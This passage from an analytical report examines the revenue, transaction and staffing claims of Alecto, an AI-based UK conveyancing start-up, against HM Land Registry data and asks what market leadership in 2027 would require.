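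If Alecto's clients lost money in a similar way, they would have to apply to the CLC's compensation fund instead. The CLC regulates far fewer firms than the SRA, so those firms would find it much harder to cover a £30 million bill.

A start-up is more likely to close because it runs out of cash. That should be less damaging, because a law firm has to keep clients' money separate from its own and can't use it to pay wages. Clients would still need new conveyancers, and handing over their files could take longer if they were in software that only Alecto used.

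## What Alecto's growth figures measure

Alecto supplied the three growth figures published with its funding round. Rose reports that it reached £6 million in annualised revenue within eight months of trading, has acted on more than £1 billion of property transactions, and has grown from three staff in January 2026 to 85. These figures can't be checked against the accounts that Endole summarises, which stop at December 2024, when the law firm still belonged to Gen H. Accounts for 2025 would also end before Alecto opened.

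### £6 million a year

Alecto's £6 million is annualised revenue, not the amount it has earned. Annualised revenue is the revenue from a short period scaled up to a year, so if Alecto multiplied its latest month by 12, it took in £500,000 that month. It launched around the beginning of February, so the end of its eighth month falls around the start of October.

Total revenue for those eight months was probably a little over £2 million. If monthly revenue grew by the same amount each month, from £62,500 in the first to £500,000 in the eighth, the total would be £2.25 million. At an assumed fee of £1,500 per matter, that is 1,500 matters, about 333 of them in the last month.

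None of the coverage gives Alecto's prices, and an average fee of £1,500 may be too high. QLaw's *Get a Quote / Prices* lists typical fees of £900 to £1,800 plus VAT for a freehold purchase and £800 to £1,500 for a sale, with £250 to £750 extra for a leasehold. According to Young, Alecto says it offers a premium service at a "mass-market price". At an average fee of £1,000, Alecto would need 500 matters a month to reach the same revenue.

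The announcement doesn't specify which period's revenue Alecto used to calculate the annual figure, and an unusually busy month would make that figure too high. It also doesn't specify whether revenue includes the search and registration fees that Alecto collects and passes on to others. If it does, the firm's own income is lower than £6 million a year.

The growth figures depend even more on when Alecto counts a fee. A firm could count it when the client signs up, gradually as the work progresses, or when the purchase completes. In a fast-growing firm, these methods give very different figures, because a purchase takes about four months and new clients far outnumber finished cases. Alecto's predecessor, Gen H Legal, took £500 up front to start the searches and the rest of its fees on completion, according to Gen H.

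Gen H Legal also charged clients whose purchases never completed. Mortgage Soup's *Gen H Legal introduces fixed fee guarantee* reports that the charge was a percentage of the full fee, depending on how far the case had got. Clients could avoid it by paying an extra £175 plus VAT at the start. If Alecto kept these terms, some of its revenue comes from purchases that never reach the Land Registry.

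### Doubling every three months, or a straight line

Jack & Jill's recruitment advert for Alecto, online by 8 April, gave its annualised revenue as $2 million two months after launch. A later version changed this to "$2M+". The announcement gave $8 million at eight months, so annualised revenue doubled about every three months.

Lawhive's chief executive told Fortune in February 2026 that the company's annual revenue had grown sevenfold in a year to more than $35 million, which is a doubling about every four months. Alecto's growth rate is higher, but it started from almost nothing, and early growth from such a small base is usually fast.

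The same two figures also fit a straight line. A firm that started at zero and added $1 million of annualised revenue every month would have $2 million after two months and $8 million after eight. By the end of 2027, Alecto would reach about $23 million a year (£17 million) at that steady pace, or about $256 million (£192 million) if it kept doubling. Two data points aren't enough to tell which path it is on. Growth through hiring tends to be closer to a straight line, since each new conveyancer adds a similar amount of capacity. Software that lets each person handle more cases could produce faster growth.

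The April figure is also evidence of how Alecto counts its revenue. $2 million a year is about £125,000 a month, or 83 matters at £1,500 each. Fraser Dawbarns' *Residential Conveyancing Prices* puts an uncomplicated purchase at 10 to 14 weeks, so a buyer who hired Alecto on its first day would have completed in mid-April at the earliest, when the advert was already online. Almost none of the £125,000 can have come from purchases that Alecto had both started and finished.

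Some of it may have come from cases Alecto inherited from Gen H Legal. But that firm's turnover was under £1 million a year in its 2024 accounts, or less than £83,000 a month, so it would have needed to grow considerably in 2025 to supply the whole amount. Remortgages, which usually take less time than purchases, could also account for some of it. The simplest explanation is that Alecto counts at least part of a fee when it takes on the client.

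### £1 billion "acted on"

The £1 billion is the value of the clients' homes. At an average price of £300,000, that would be about 3,333 transactions. That price is realistic for a national firm, since HM Land Registry put the average home in England at £293,000 in November 2025.

But £2.25 million of revenue at £1,500 a matter accounts for only 1,500 transactions, less than half of 3,333. A lower fee or more expensive homes would narrow the gap. The table shows the average home price that would bring the total to £1 billion if Alecto had acted only on the matters that produced its first eight months of revenue.

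| Average fee | Matters in the eighth month | Matters in eight months | Average home price needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 500 | 2,250 | £444,000 |
| £1,500 | 333 | 1,500 | £667,000 |
| £2,000 | 250 | 1,125 | £889,000 |

Alecto is based in London and may have many clients there, so an average of £444,000 is plausible, but £667,000 is much harder to believe for a firm that advertises mass-market prices.

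Open matters are a better explanation, because a conveyancer has "acted on" a purchase as soon as they start work, even if the buyer is months away from moving. Suppose Alecto counts revenue only on completion, each matter takes four months, and its monthly completions keep rising by the same amount. At the end of the eighth month, about 1,750 matters would then be open, all due to complete over the next four months. Adding the 1,500 already completed gives 3,250, worth £975 million.

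That is very close to £1 billion, but it doesn't prove that Alecto counts revenue on completion. If it counts fees when clients sign up, the 1,500 matters already include the open ones. Alecto would have taken on roughly another 580 between the start of October and the announcement in mid-November, for a total of about 2,080, which would reach £1 billion if the average home cost £480,000. If the fee were £1,000, there would be about 3,125 matters, and the average price would need to be only £320,000.

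Failed purchases probably also count, since Alecto did act on them. About one agreed sale in four falls through, so several hundred of the transactions may never complete. Alecto could also count a sale twice when it acts for both the buyer and the seller. The announcement doesn't give a start date for the £1 billion, so the total could include homes the same company handled as Gen H Legal from 2022. Gen H Legal's turnover was under £1 million, which would represent at most about 670 matters a year, worth £200 million.

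The figure is therefore believable, but it is a weak measure of what Alecto has achieved. It includes new purchases, and probably failed ones, as well as completed ones, and a firm can increase it just by attracting wealthier clients.

### 85 staff

Alecto employs about 28 times as many people as it did in January. The starting figure of three may date from before the purchase of Gen H Legal, which had fewer than ten staff. Even if so, Alecto must still have hired more than 70 people.

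Annualised revenue of £6 million and a staff of 85 give about £70,600 per employee, but the two figures probably come from different dates. If Alecto hired at an even pace, it had about 73 staff at the start of October, when its eighth month ended, and annualised revenue per employee would be about £82,000.

Either figure is low compared with what Alecto probably pays. If wages average £75,000 per employee, they alone would exceed its annualised revenue, and it also has to pay for insurance, software and marketing. Alecto is almost certainly losing money, which is normal for a start-up.

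Lawhive had about 500 lawyers working through its platform when its revenue passed $35 million. That works out at about $70,000 (£52,500) per lawyer. The comparison is rough because some of the lawyers may work part time and the calculation leaves out Lawhive's other staff.

Caseloads provide a rough benchmark for revenue per employee at an established conveyancing firm. Keith's target implies that a typical fee-earner has around 100 open cases. If each case lasts four months and a quarter fail, a fee-earner completes 225 a year, which at £1,500 each brings in about £337,500. With two other employees supporting each fee-earner, that is £112,500 per employee. Alecto's revenue per employee is well below this, although the benchmark depends heavily on the assumed fee and number of support staff.

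Alecto's own caseloads don't look high either. If it counts revenue on completion, it had about 1,750 open matters at the end of its eighth month. If it counts fees when clients sign up, it had about 1,080, before subtracting any that had failed. Assuming half of its 85 staff run cases, each had between 25 and 41 cases. To exceed the usual 100 each, Alecto would need fewer than 18 people running cases.

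Alecto's published figures contain no evidence yet that its conveyancers handle more work than those at other firms. So far, its revenue growth looks like what a well-funded firm could achieve by hiring quickly. The figures don't rule out a large gain from AI, since many of the staff are new and may not have full caseloads.

### 23 applications against 10,396

Rose compared Alecto's claims with public records. According to HM Land Registry's statistics, Alecto made 23 applications relating to registered land in October. ONP Solicitors, one of the largest conveyancing firms, made 10,396, or about 450 times as many.

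The wording matches a category that HM Land Registry's *Transaction Data* calls a "dealing", which covers transfers of ownership, new mortgages and notices on land that is already registered. Remortgages and most ordinary house purchases are dealings. First registrations and new leases have their own categories, as do transfers of part of a title, which are common when a developer sells new houses. A count of dealings would therefore understate the size of a firm with many buyers of new-build homes.

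Rose compared dealings with dealings, so the comparison is fair in that respect. HM Land Registry's *October 2026 Transaction Data* (2026) lists 36,001 applications for ONP, under the name O'Neill Patient, but that total includes searches and requests for copies of documents.

The month is probably wrong, however. HM Land Registry releases each month's data on the 15th working day of the next month, according to its *July 2026 Transaction Data* (2026). The October data were therefore due on 20 November, two days after Rose's article. The latest figures available to Rose were in the registry's *September 2026 Transaction Data* (2026), which came out on 21 October.

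The registry's website may explain the mix-up. On HM Land Registry's *Download Transaction Data* (2026), the latest files were dated 22 May, when the April data were due, but the list of previous files also started with "April". This suggests the site labels older files by the month of publication. Rose's "October" figures almost certainly cover applications that the registry completed in September, Alecto's eighth month of trading.

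### Can delays explain the difference?

An application appears in the data only after HM Land Registry has finished processing it. The registry warns that its figures show how many applications it was able to process and don't necessarily reflect market activity. In July it completed 402,753 applications for register updates, 15% more than in June. In August the number fell to 348,570.

The delay matters little for an established firm such as ONP, because old applications leave the queue as new ones join it, but it matters much more for Alecto. A buyer who hired Alecto in May would typically complete in September, and the registry takes more than three months to process about a third of changes to existing titles. The sales Alecto handles don't appear under its name, because the buyer's conveyancer makes the application.

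To test whether this is enough, the table estimates how many of Alecto's September purchases should have gone through within a day. The registry completes 35.9% of changes to existing titles that quickly. The estimate assumes that half of Alecto's matters are purchases, that its business grew evenly and that its average fee is £1,500.

| | Revenue counted on completion | Revenue counted when clients sign up |
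|---|---|---|
| Matters completed in September | 333 | 125 |
| Purchases among them | 167 | 63 |
| Registered within a day | 60 | 22 |

The 125 in the right-hand column are the 167 clients who would have signed up in May, minus the quarter whose purchases or sales would have fallen through. Older applications would also have reached the front of the queue in September. Including them raises the expected totals to about 100 if revenue is counted on completion and about 30 if it is counted when clients sign up.

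The actual figure was 23. Delays can therefore explain most of the difference if Alecto counts fees when it takes on a client, but not if it counts them on completion. The April revenue figure supported the same conclusion.

The estimate is rough. The registry's one-day cases are mostly simple changes, and a purchase with a new mortgage may be less likely to qualify, which would lower the expected number. A £1,000 fee would imply 50% more matters, which would raise it. Getting from 100 down to 23 would still take several favourable assumptions.

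### Other explanations

HM Land Registry could also list Alecto's applications under another name. It credits each application to the account number on the form, and some accounts belong to companies that order documents for many law firms. InfoTrack had the most applications in October, with 228,677, and the software company Orbital came second with 47,051.

This probably explains little of the difference. These companies most likely order mainly searches and copies of title registers, and Rose's comparison leaves out both. Alecto also appears under its own name, so it files at least some applications itself. Even if it has an older account in Gen H Legal's name, it would have little reason to keep using it for most of its work eight months after the takeover.

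Alecto could also be slow to apply, because a firm that has grown this quickly might well fall behind on paperwork after completion. But a long delay would put its clients at risk once the protection from their final searches ran out.

Alecto is not yet a large conveyancer. ONP's count of dealings was about 165 times Alecto's September purchases if Alecto completed 63, and about 60 times if it completed 167. ONP's count may include remortgages, so these ratios may not compare house purchases alone.

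### Which data would settle it

Rose gives a figure for only one month, and a count as small as 23 can easily vary by several applications by chance. HM Land Registry publishes the number of applications by each account holder every month, so outsiders can track Alecto's applications from its launch.

The registry's monthly file of searches could give an earlier signal, because the final search before completion appears there without the delay of registration. But Alecto may order its searches through a supplier such as InfoTrack, and they would then appear under the supplier's name.

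According to HM Land Registry's *Technical specification*, the requisition data exclude applications that the registry has received but not yet completed, so they wouldn't reveal a backlog. Alecto could settle the question by publishing how many applications it has submitted. If it had submitted 100 or more in September and the registry had completed only 23, the queue would be the main explanation. If it had submitted about 25, its completed purchases would be far too few to account for £500,000 a month of finished work.

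If Alecto includes fees in its revenue when clients sign up, its monthly count of completed applications should also rise soon. Most of the clients behind its £500,000 month would complete around January 2027. By the same method as before, the registry should then be completing at least 70 of Alecto's applications a month. If the count is still close to 23, delays will no longer be a good explanation, and the £6 million will be much harder to believe.

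## What becoming the leading provider in 2027 would require

Alecto hasn't defined "leading". It could mean handling the most matters, earning the most revenue, giving the best service or getting the most referrals from estate agents and mortgage brokers. Young reports that Alecto plans to build relationships with agents and brokers who want faster completions and better service for their customers. That is how it hopes to win clients, but it isn't a target anyone could check.

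### What "leading" could mean

The number of matters is the easiest measure to check, because HM Land Registry publishes each account holder's completed applications every month. Revenue takes longer to check, since company accounts come out many months after the period they cover. Referral agreements are private, so there is no obvious way to rank firms by them.

Service has no official measure either. The government consulted on publishing information about property professionals' services, but dropped the idea in its *Home buying and selling reform roadmap*, partly because it feared perverse incentives. Instead, it plans to publish an advisory charter in 2027, and firms will assess themselves against it. Alecto could therefore cite good reviews to call itself the leader in service, and rivals would struggle to disprove it.

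Alecto could lead the UK market by volume without handling any Scottish sales. Its job adverts cover only England and Wales, but most UK sales take place there, so the largest firm in England and Wales is very likely the largest in the UK.

### A market with no dominant firm

Alecto values the UK conveyancing market at about £2.5 billion a year. The research company IRN estimates that the market's value grew by 7.0% in 2025 and forecasts another 6.1% for 2026, according to Today's Conveyancer. IRN counted 5,904 law firms doing conveyancing in January 2026, down from 6,763 in September 2021.

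No firm has a large share of the conveyancing market. In the last quarter of 2025, the top five firms handled 6.04% of transactions and the top 20 handled 14.14%, according to Legal Futures' *Conveyancing sector sees steady caseload growth amid easing market consolidation*.

Taylor Rose ranks first and ONP second in two counts. Legal Futures' *“Tough winter ahead for conveyancers,” research warns* covers completed transactions in the year to March 2025. Access Legal's *The State of the UK Conveyancing Market 2026* (2026) covers Land Registry applications over the 15 months to June 2026. Enact, another large conveyancing firm, ranks above ONP in HM Land Registry's own list, which includes searches and requests for documents. A dash means the source's published summary has no figure.

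| What the source counts | Taylor Rose | ONP | Enact | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed transactions, year to March 2025 | 16,714 | 9,531 | — | Legal Futures |
| Applications, April 2025 to June 2026 | 33,395 | 17,501 | — | Access Legal |
| Dealings in one month, autumn 2026 | — | 10,396 | — | Rose |
| All applications and requests, October 2026 | — | 36,001 | 38,016 | HM Land Registry |

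Access Legal's totals appear to include only applications that involve a sale. There were 1.40 million of these in the period, so 33,395 is a 2.4% share, close to Taylor Rose's 2.35% in the Legal Futures count. The country's largest residential conveyancer therefore handles only about one sale in 42.

ONP's 17,501 applications average about 1,167 a month, a ninth of the 10,396 dealings that Rose reported for a single month, so most of ONP's dealings are probably remortgages and other changes that don't involve a sale. Alecto could overtake every other firm in house sales with far fewer than 10,396 dealings a month.

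The registry doesn't publish revenue, but market share allows a rough estimate. If Taylor Rose earns 2.4% of a £2.5 billion market, its conveyancing revenue is about £60 million a year, ten times Alecto's annualised £6 million. The same method gives £31 million for ONP, which is probably too low because it ignores the firm's remortgage work. The method doesn't work for Enact because its total mixes applications with searches.

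### Why data suppliers top the Land Registry's list

HM Land Registry's list of top customers isn't a ranking of conveyancers. InfoTrack and Orbital took the first two places in October, and Landmark came fifth with 26,470. In July, the bank HBOS came third with 43,848.

Most of the registry's work is answering requests for information. In 2025/26 it processed 4.6 million register changes and received 22.7 million information requests, almost five for every change (Ahmed, 2026, *Register changes hit 4.6 million as digital applications reach 98%*). Official copies of registers made up 56% of October's total.

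Copies ordered through a supplier count under the supplier's name, so a company that serves hundreds of law firms can outrank all of them. HBOS probably appears because it files applications about its own mortgages.

### How fast Alecto would have to grow

HM Land Registry completed 23 of Alecto's dealings in the same month that it completed 10,396 of ONP's. To match ONP's figure by December 2027, 14 months after October 2026, Alecto would need about 452 times as many completions a month. That is slightly fewer than nine doublings, or one every 1.6 months. If both figures are for September, Alecto would have 15 months and could double every 1.7 months.

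The figure of 23 understates Alecto's current work because registration takes so long. If Alecto instead starts from 333 matters a month, the estimate based on its revenue, it would need to grow about 31-fold, doubling every 2.8 months. Even this understates the growth required, because only the purchases among those 333 matters lead to applications.

Taylor Rose is a better benchmark for a firm that wants to lead in house moves. It averaged about 2,226 sale applications a month in Access Legal's data. The table shows what Alecto would need to reach either firm's level, assuming half of its 333 matters are purchases.

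| Starting point, per month | Target, per month | Growth needed | Alecto must double every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 completed dealings | 10,396 (ONP) | 452-fold | 1.6 months |
| 333 matters | 10,396 (ONP) | 31-fold | 2.8 months |
| 23 completed dealings | 2,226 (Taylor Rose) | 97-fold | 2.1 months |
| 167 purchases | 2,226 (Taylor Rose) | 13-fold | 3.7 months |

Alecto's annualised revenue has doubled about every three months so far, so the last row is possible in theory. But if the number of matters it completes each month keeps rising by about 42, the average monthly increase since it opened, it will complete about 920 a month by December 2027. Around 460 of those would be purchases, a fifth of Taylor Rose's total.

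Alecto also has less time than the table suggests. A purchase takes about four months, so most of the buyers whose applications are made in December would have to hire Alecto by August.

To grow that quickly, Alecto needs AI to cut the cost of each matter, and it needs clients to notice a better service. Agents and brokers have to send it work, and lenders have to keep accepting the firm. It also has to maintain quality while hiring many more people.

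### Cheaper matters

Suppose a team of three completes 225 matters a year, with one fee-earner on £50,000 and two support staff on £30,000 each. Their wages come to £489 per matter. If AI lets the same team handle twice as many matters, wages fall to £244 per matter, a saving equal to about 16% of a £1,500 fee.

Conveyancers in a Landmark survey estimated that they spend 34% of their day chasing other people or being chased (Rose, 2026, *Conveyancers "can see path" to home-buying reform*). If AI took over all of this, each conveyancer could handle about 52% more cases. Doubling the caseload would require AI to do a good deal of the legal work too.

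Alecto's published figures don't yet show higher caseloads, and to use AI it has to pay engineers and buy access to language models. If the firm grows quickly, though, it can spread the engineers' wages over more matters, so its cost per matter could fall even if it looks high now.

Established firms can buy similar software. Access Legal says its newest case management system saves each fee-earner up to five hours a week, or about 13% of a 37.5-hour week. Access Legal sells the system, so this is probably close to the best case. The head of its legal business told Solicitors Journal that technology is the "natural answer" for firms that want to grow without hiring, which is also Alecto's argument.

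Some of these rivals also have outside money. In March 2026 the private equity firm Alcuin Capital Partners invested in Muve's parent company, according to Osborne Clarke.

Alecto's best reply is that buying software is much easier than redesigning a firm around it. That is plausible, but a traditional firm that already handles 2,000 sales a month can stay ahead of Alecto in 2027 without matching its efficiency, as long as it doesn't lose many clients.

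### Better service

Conveyd provides some evidence that an AI-based service can be much faster. Its completions can take six weeks on average, according to Artificial Lawyer's *NewMod Conveyd Raises £2.5m For AI-Backed Conveyancing* (2025), compared with Landmark's average of almost 18 weeks. But the article doesn't say when the six weeks start, and Conveyd may have taken on simpler cases than most firms.

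Ordinary conveyancing is also improving. Conveyancers told Landmark that a third of their files needed extra enquiries because information was missing or wrong, down from 43% a year earlier and 51% the year before that. The time they spent chasing or being chased fell from 41% of the day to 34%. Alecto therefore has to outperform competitors that are getting better. It also can't make the other firms in a chain work faster.

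Keeping clients informed depends much less on other people. Access Legal's analysis of 1,388 Trustpilot reviews found that communication and responsiveness are among clients' top concerns. Rose reports that Koala Legal, the Sheffield start-up, uses AI to answer clients' WhatsApp messages and lets estate agents request updates through a portal. Its co-founder, Ashley Tate, compares conveyancing to ordering a taxi before Uber, when customers didn't know whether the car was coming. Alecto could offer a noticeably better service this way even if purchases took just as long.

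### Referrals and what they cost

Most people rarely need a conveyancer, so they often use one their estate agent suggests. James Munro, an official at National Trading Standards, once estimated that around three-quarters of buyers follow the agent's suggestion, according to Legal Futures' *Transparency "will cure ills" of conveyancing referral fees*. The estimate is several years old, but it explains why Alecto is courting agents and brokers as well as advertising to the public.

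Many conveyancers pay a referral fee for each client. Legal Futures' *CLC warns of “regulatory blind spots” on referral fees* reports that an interim review by the CLC found fees of £50 to £900 plus VAT, with some larger estate agents asking for the most. A £900 payment would be more than half of a £1,500 conveyancing fee and almost four times the £244 that Alecto saved in the example by doubling its caseloads. Even a very efficient firm could lose most of the benefit of its AI to estate agents.

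The CLC allows these payments but requires firms to tell clients about them. Firms must put agreements to share fees in writing and review their arrangements periodically, according to the Law Society Gazette. They must also publish the fee, or the average fee, on their websites.

Compliance is poor. Of the 12 firms the CLC studied closely, five couldn't produce written agreements, and their websites mostly broke the publication rules. Clients often learned about a referral arrangement only when they hired the firm or afterwards, too late to help them choose.

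Estate agents may recommend a conveyancer, but the Property Ombudsman's codes of practice don't allow them to require buyers to use their in-house services to get a property. *The Property Ombudsman issues guidance for homebuyers to spot conditional selling* (Tuahene, 2026) reports that the ombudsman issued new guidance after a BBC documentary showed some agents pressuring buyers in this way.

A ban would help a new firm that competes on service, but it looks unlikely. The CLC's June 2026 interim report found no evidence to support a ban or a cap, according to Today's Conveyancer. The regulator has since opened two surveys, so its position could still change.

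Three of the CLC's 12 firms got at least 85% of their work from referrals, and three got less than 15%. Alecto could therefore win some clients directly, but advertising for them might cost as much as a referral fee.

The most encouraging evidence for Alecto comes from Koala. Tate says estate agents will "significantly reduce" their referral fees in return for better service, and most of Koala's work now comes from agents in Sheffield. An agent usually gets paid only when a sale completes, so a reliable conveyancer can be worth more to the agent than a referral fee. But one start-up's experience in one city is weak evidence about national estate agency chains, which may own a conveyancing business or have long-standing agreements with one.

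Alecto also has Rice's contacts from the mortgage industry, though knowing a broker isn't the same as getting regular business from them.

Around a quarter of agreed sales fail, so Alecto would need about 5,900 new clients a month to match Taylor Rose's 2,226 monthly purchases and handle an equal number of sales. If each estate agency branch sent Alecto five clients a month, it would need nearly 1,200 branches.

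### Lenders and rapid hiring

Lender approval looks like the easiest condition to meet. Alecto already has its panel places, and Koala had joined most lenders' panels by November 2026 after getting its licence in April. A large lender could still become more cautious as Alecto grows and more of the lender's loans depend on the same software. Alecto would then have to show how it tests and supervises its agents.

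Hiring is harder. If each fee-earner completed 225 matters a year, Alecto would need about 240 of them to match Taylor Rose's purchases and handle as many sales. If each handled 500 open cases, which is Keith's target, it would need fewer than 50. Alecto employs 85 people, including engineers. Its need for staff depends mainly on how much of the work its AI can do.

The number of conveyancing solicitors is falling, although Alecto can also hire licensed conveyancers. Its pay, remote work and better software may attract people from traditional firms. But experienced conveyancers have to learn a new system while running live cases, and their managers will also be new.

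AI could help here because the software can run the same checks on every file, however long the conveyancer has been at the firm. It could also make weak supervision harder to notice if inexperienced staff approve its work without reading it properly.

A problem at Alecto would take time to show up in the public data. HM Land Registry published its avoidable requisition figures for April to September 2026 on 3 November. Alecto probably had fewer than 100 completed applications in that period. At the national average of 4.9%, fewer than five of them would have had fully avoidable requisitions, so one or two mistakes would change its rate a lot.

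If the registry keeps to the same timetable, it will publish figures for April to September 2027 that November, after Alecto has done most of its 2027 hiring.

### What the government's reforms would change

The government wants to make home buying in England and Wales more like the Scottish system. Its June 2026 roadmap proposes requiring sellers to prepare a "sales pack", including searches and a report on the property's condition, before listing a home. Buyers and sellers would later have to sign binding conditional contracts, with penalties for withdrawing without a good reason.

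Neither change will be compulsory in time for Alecto's 2027 target. The government plans to legislate by the end of this Parliament, which could run until 2029, but only "when parliamentary time allows". It will bring in binding contracts only after sales packs are working well. For now, sellers can prepare packs and sign reservation agreements voluntarily.

Ministers have reason to move slowly. An earlier attempt, Home Information Packs, failed after critics complained about higher costs, jargon and missing information. Conveyancers are also divided about the new plan. In the government's consultation, 38% opposed requiring both searches and a condition report at the start, and 28% supported it.

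The reforms could eventually help Alecto. Sellers would need a conveyancer before they found a buyer, so a firm that could prepare a pack quickly would be useful to estate agents. Binding contracts would also let firms finish more of the cases they start. If the failure rate fell from 25% to Scotland's 9%, a firm would complete 91 of every 100 agreed sales instead of 75, or about 21% more.

But traditional firms would get the same benefit. Complete information at the start would also leave less to chase, and chasing is one of the jobs AI does best. Landmark and other companies that sell searches might gain more than any law firm.

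The government's work on data and AI may matter more to AI-native firms. It plans to finish moving local land charges onto the national register by 2028 and to put the land register into a format that software can read by 2030. AI agents would then have fewer scanned documents to misread. It also plans, in 2027, to agree standards for AI in conveyancing with the Digital Property Market Steering Group, a joint body of officials and industry. These standards could reassure lenders about Alecto, but they could also make cautious traditional firms more willing to use AI.

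The government's AI Growth Lab offers more immediate help. It lets companies test AI with the relevant regulators involved, and is starting with legal services, including conveyancing. Applications were due to open in late summer 2026. Alecto doesn't appear to have said whether it applied.

### Other countries and other kinds of law

Alecto also plans its first foreign launch for 2027. Rice told Young that property is "where we prove the model" before the company expands. Alecto's job adverts describe conveyancing as its starting point.

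Moving into wills makes sense. People often think about a will when they buy a home, and Alecto would already have checked their identity and won some of their trust, without needing to pay an estate agent for the introduction. Alecto would also control more of the process, because wills don't involve a chain or a mortgage lender. Wills could raise Alecto's revenue per client, but they wouldn't help it handle more property matters.

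Launching abroad would be much harder. Alecto could reuse the parts of its software that send reminders and update clients, but it would have to replace the rules and checks based on English leases, Land Registry documents and British lenders' requirements. It would also need local lawyers and probably a new licence, and some countries don't let outside investors own law firms.

Lawhive shows that a British AI law firm can expand abroad. It has 450 lawyers across the UK and the United States, and it puts American consumer legal revenue at $200 billion a year, according to Today's Conveyancer. But Lawhive raised $100 million across its Series A and Series B, five times Alecto's seed round, and started several years earlier.

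Launching abroad would distract Alecto from its 2027 aim, though its investors may want the larger market. Engineers who are adapting the software to another country's property law can't improve it for English house sales at the same time, and Alecto's £15 million would have to pay for both.
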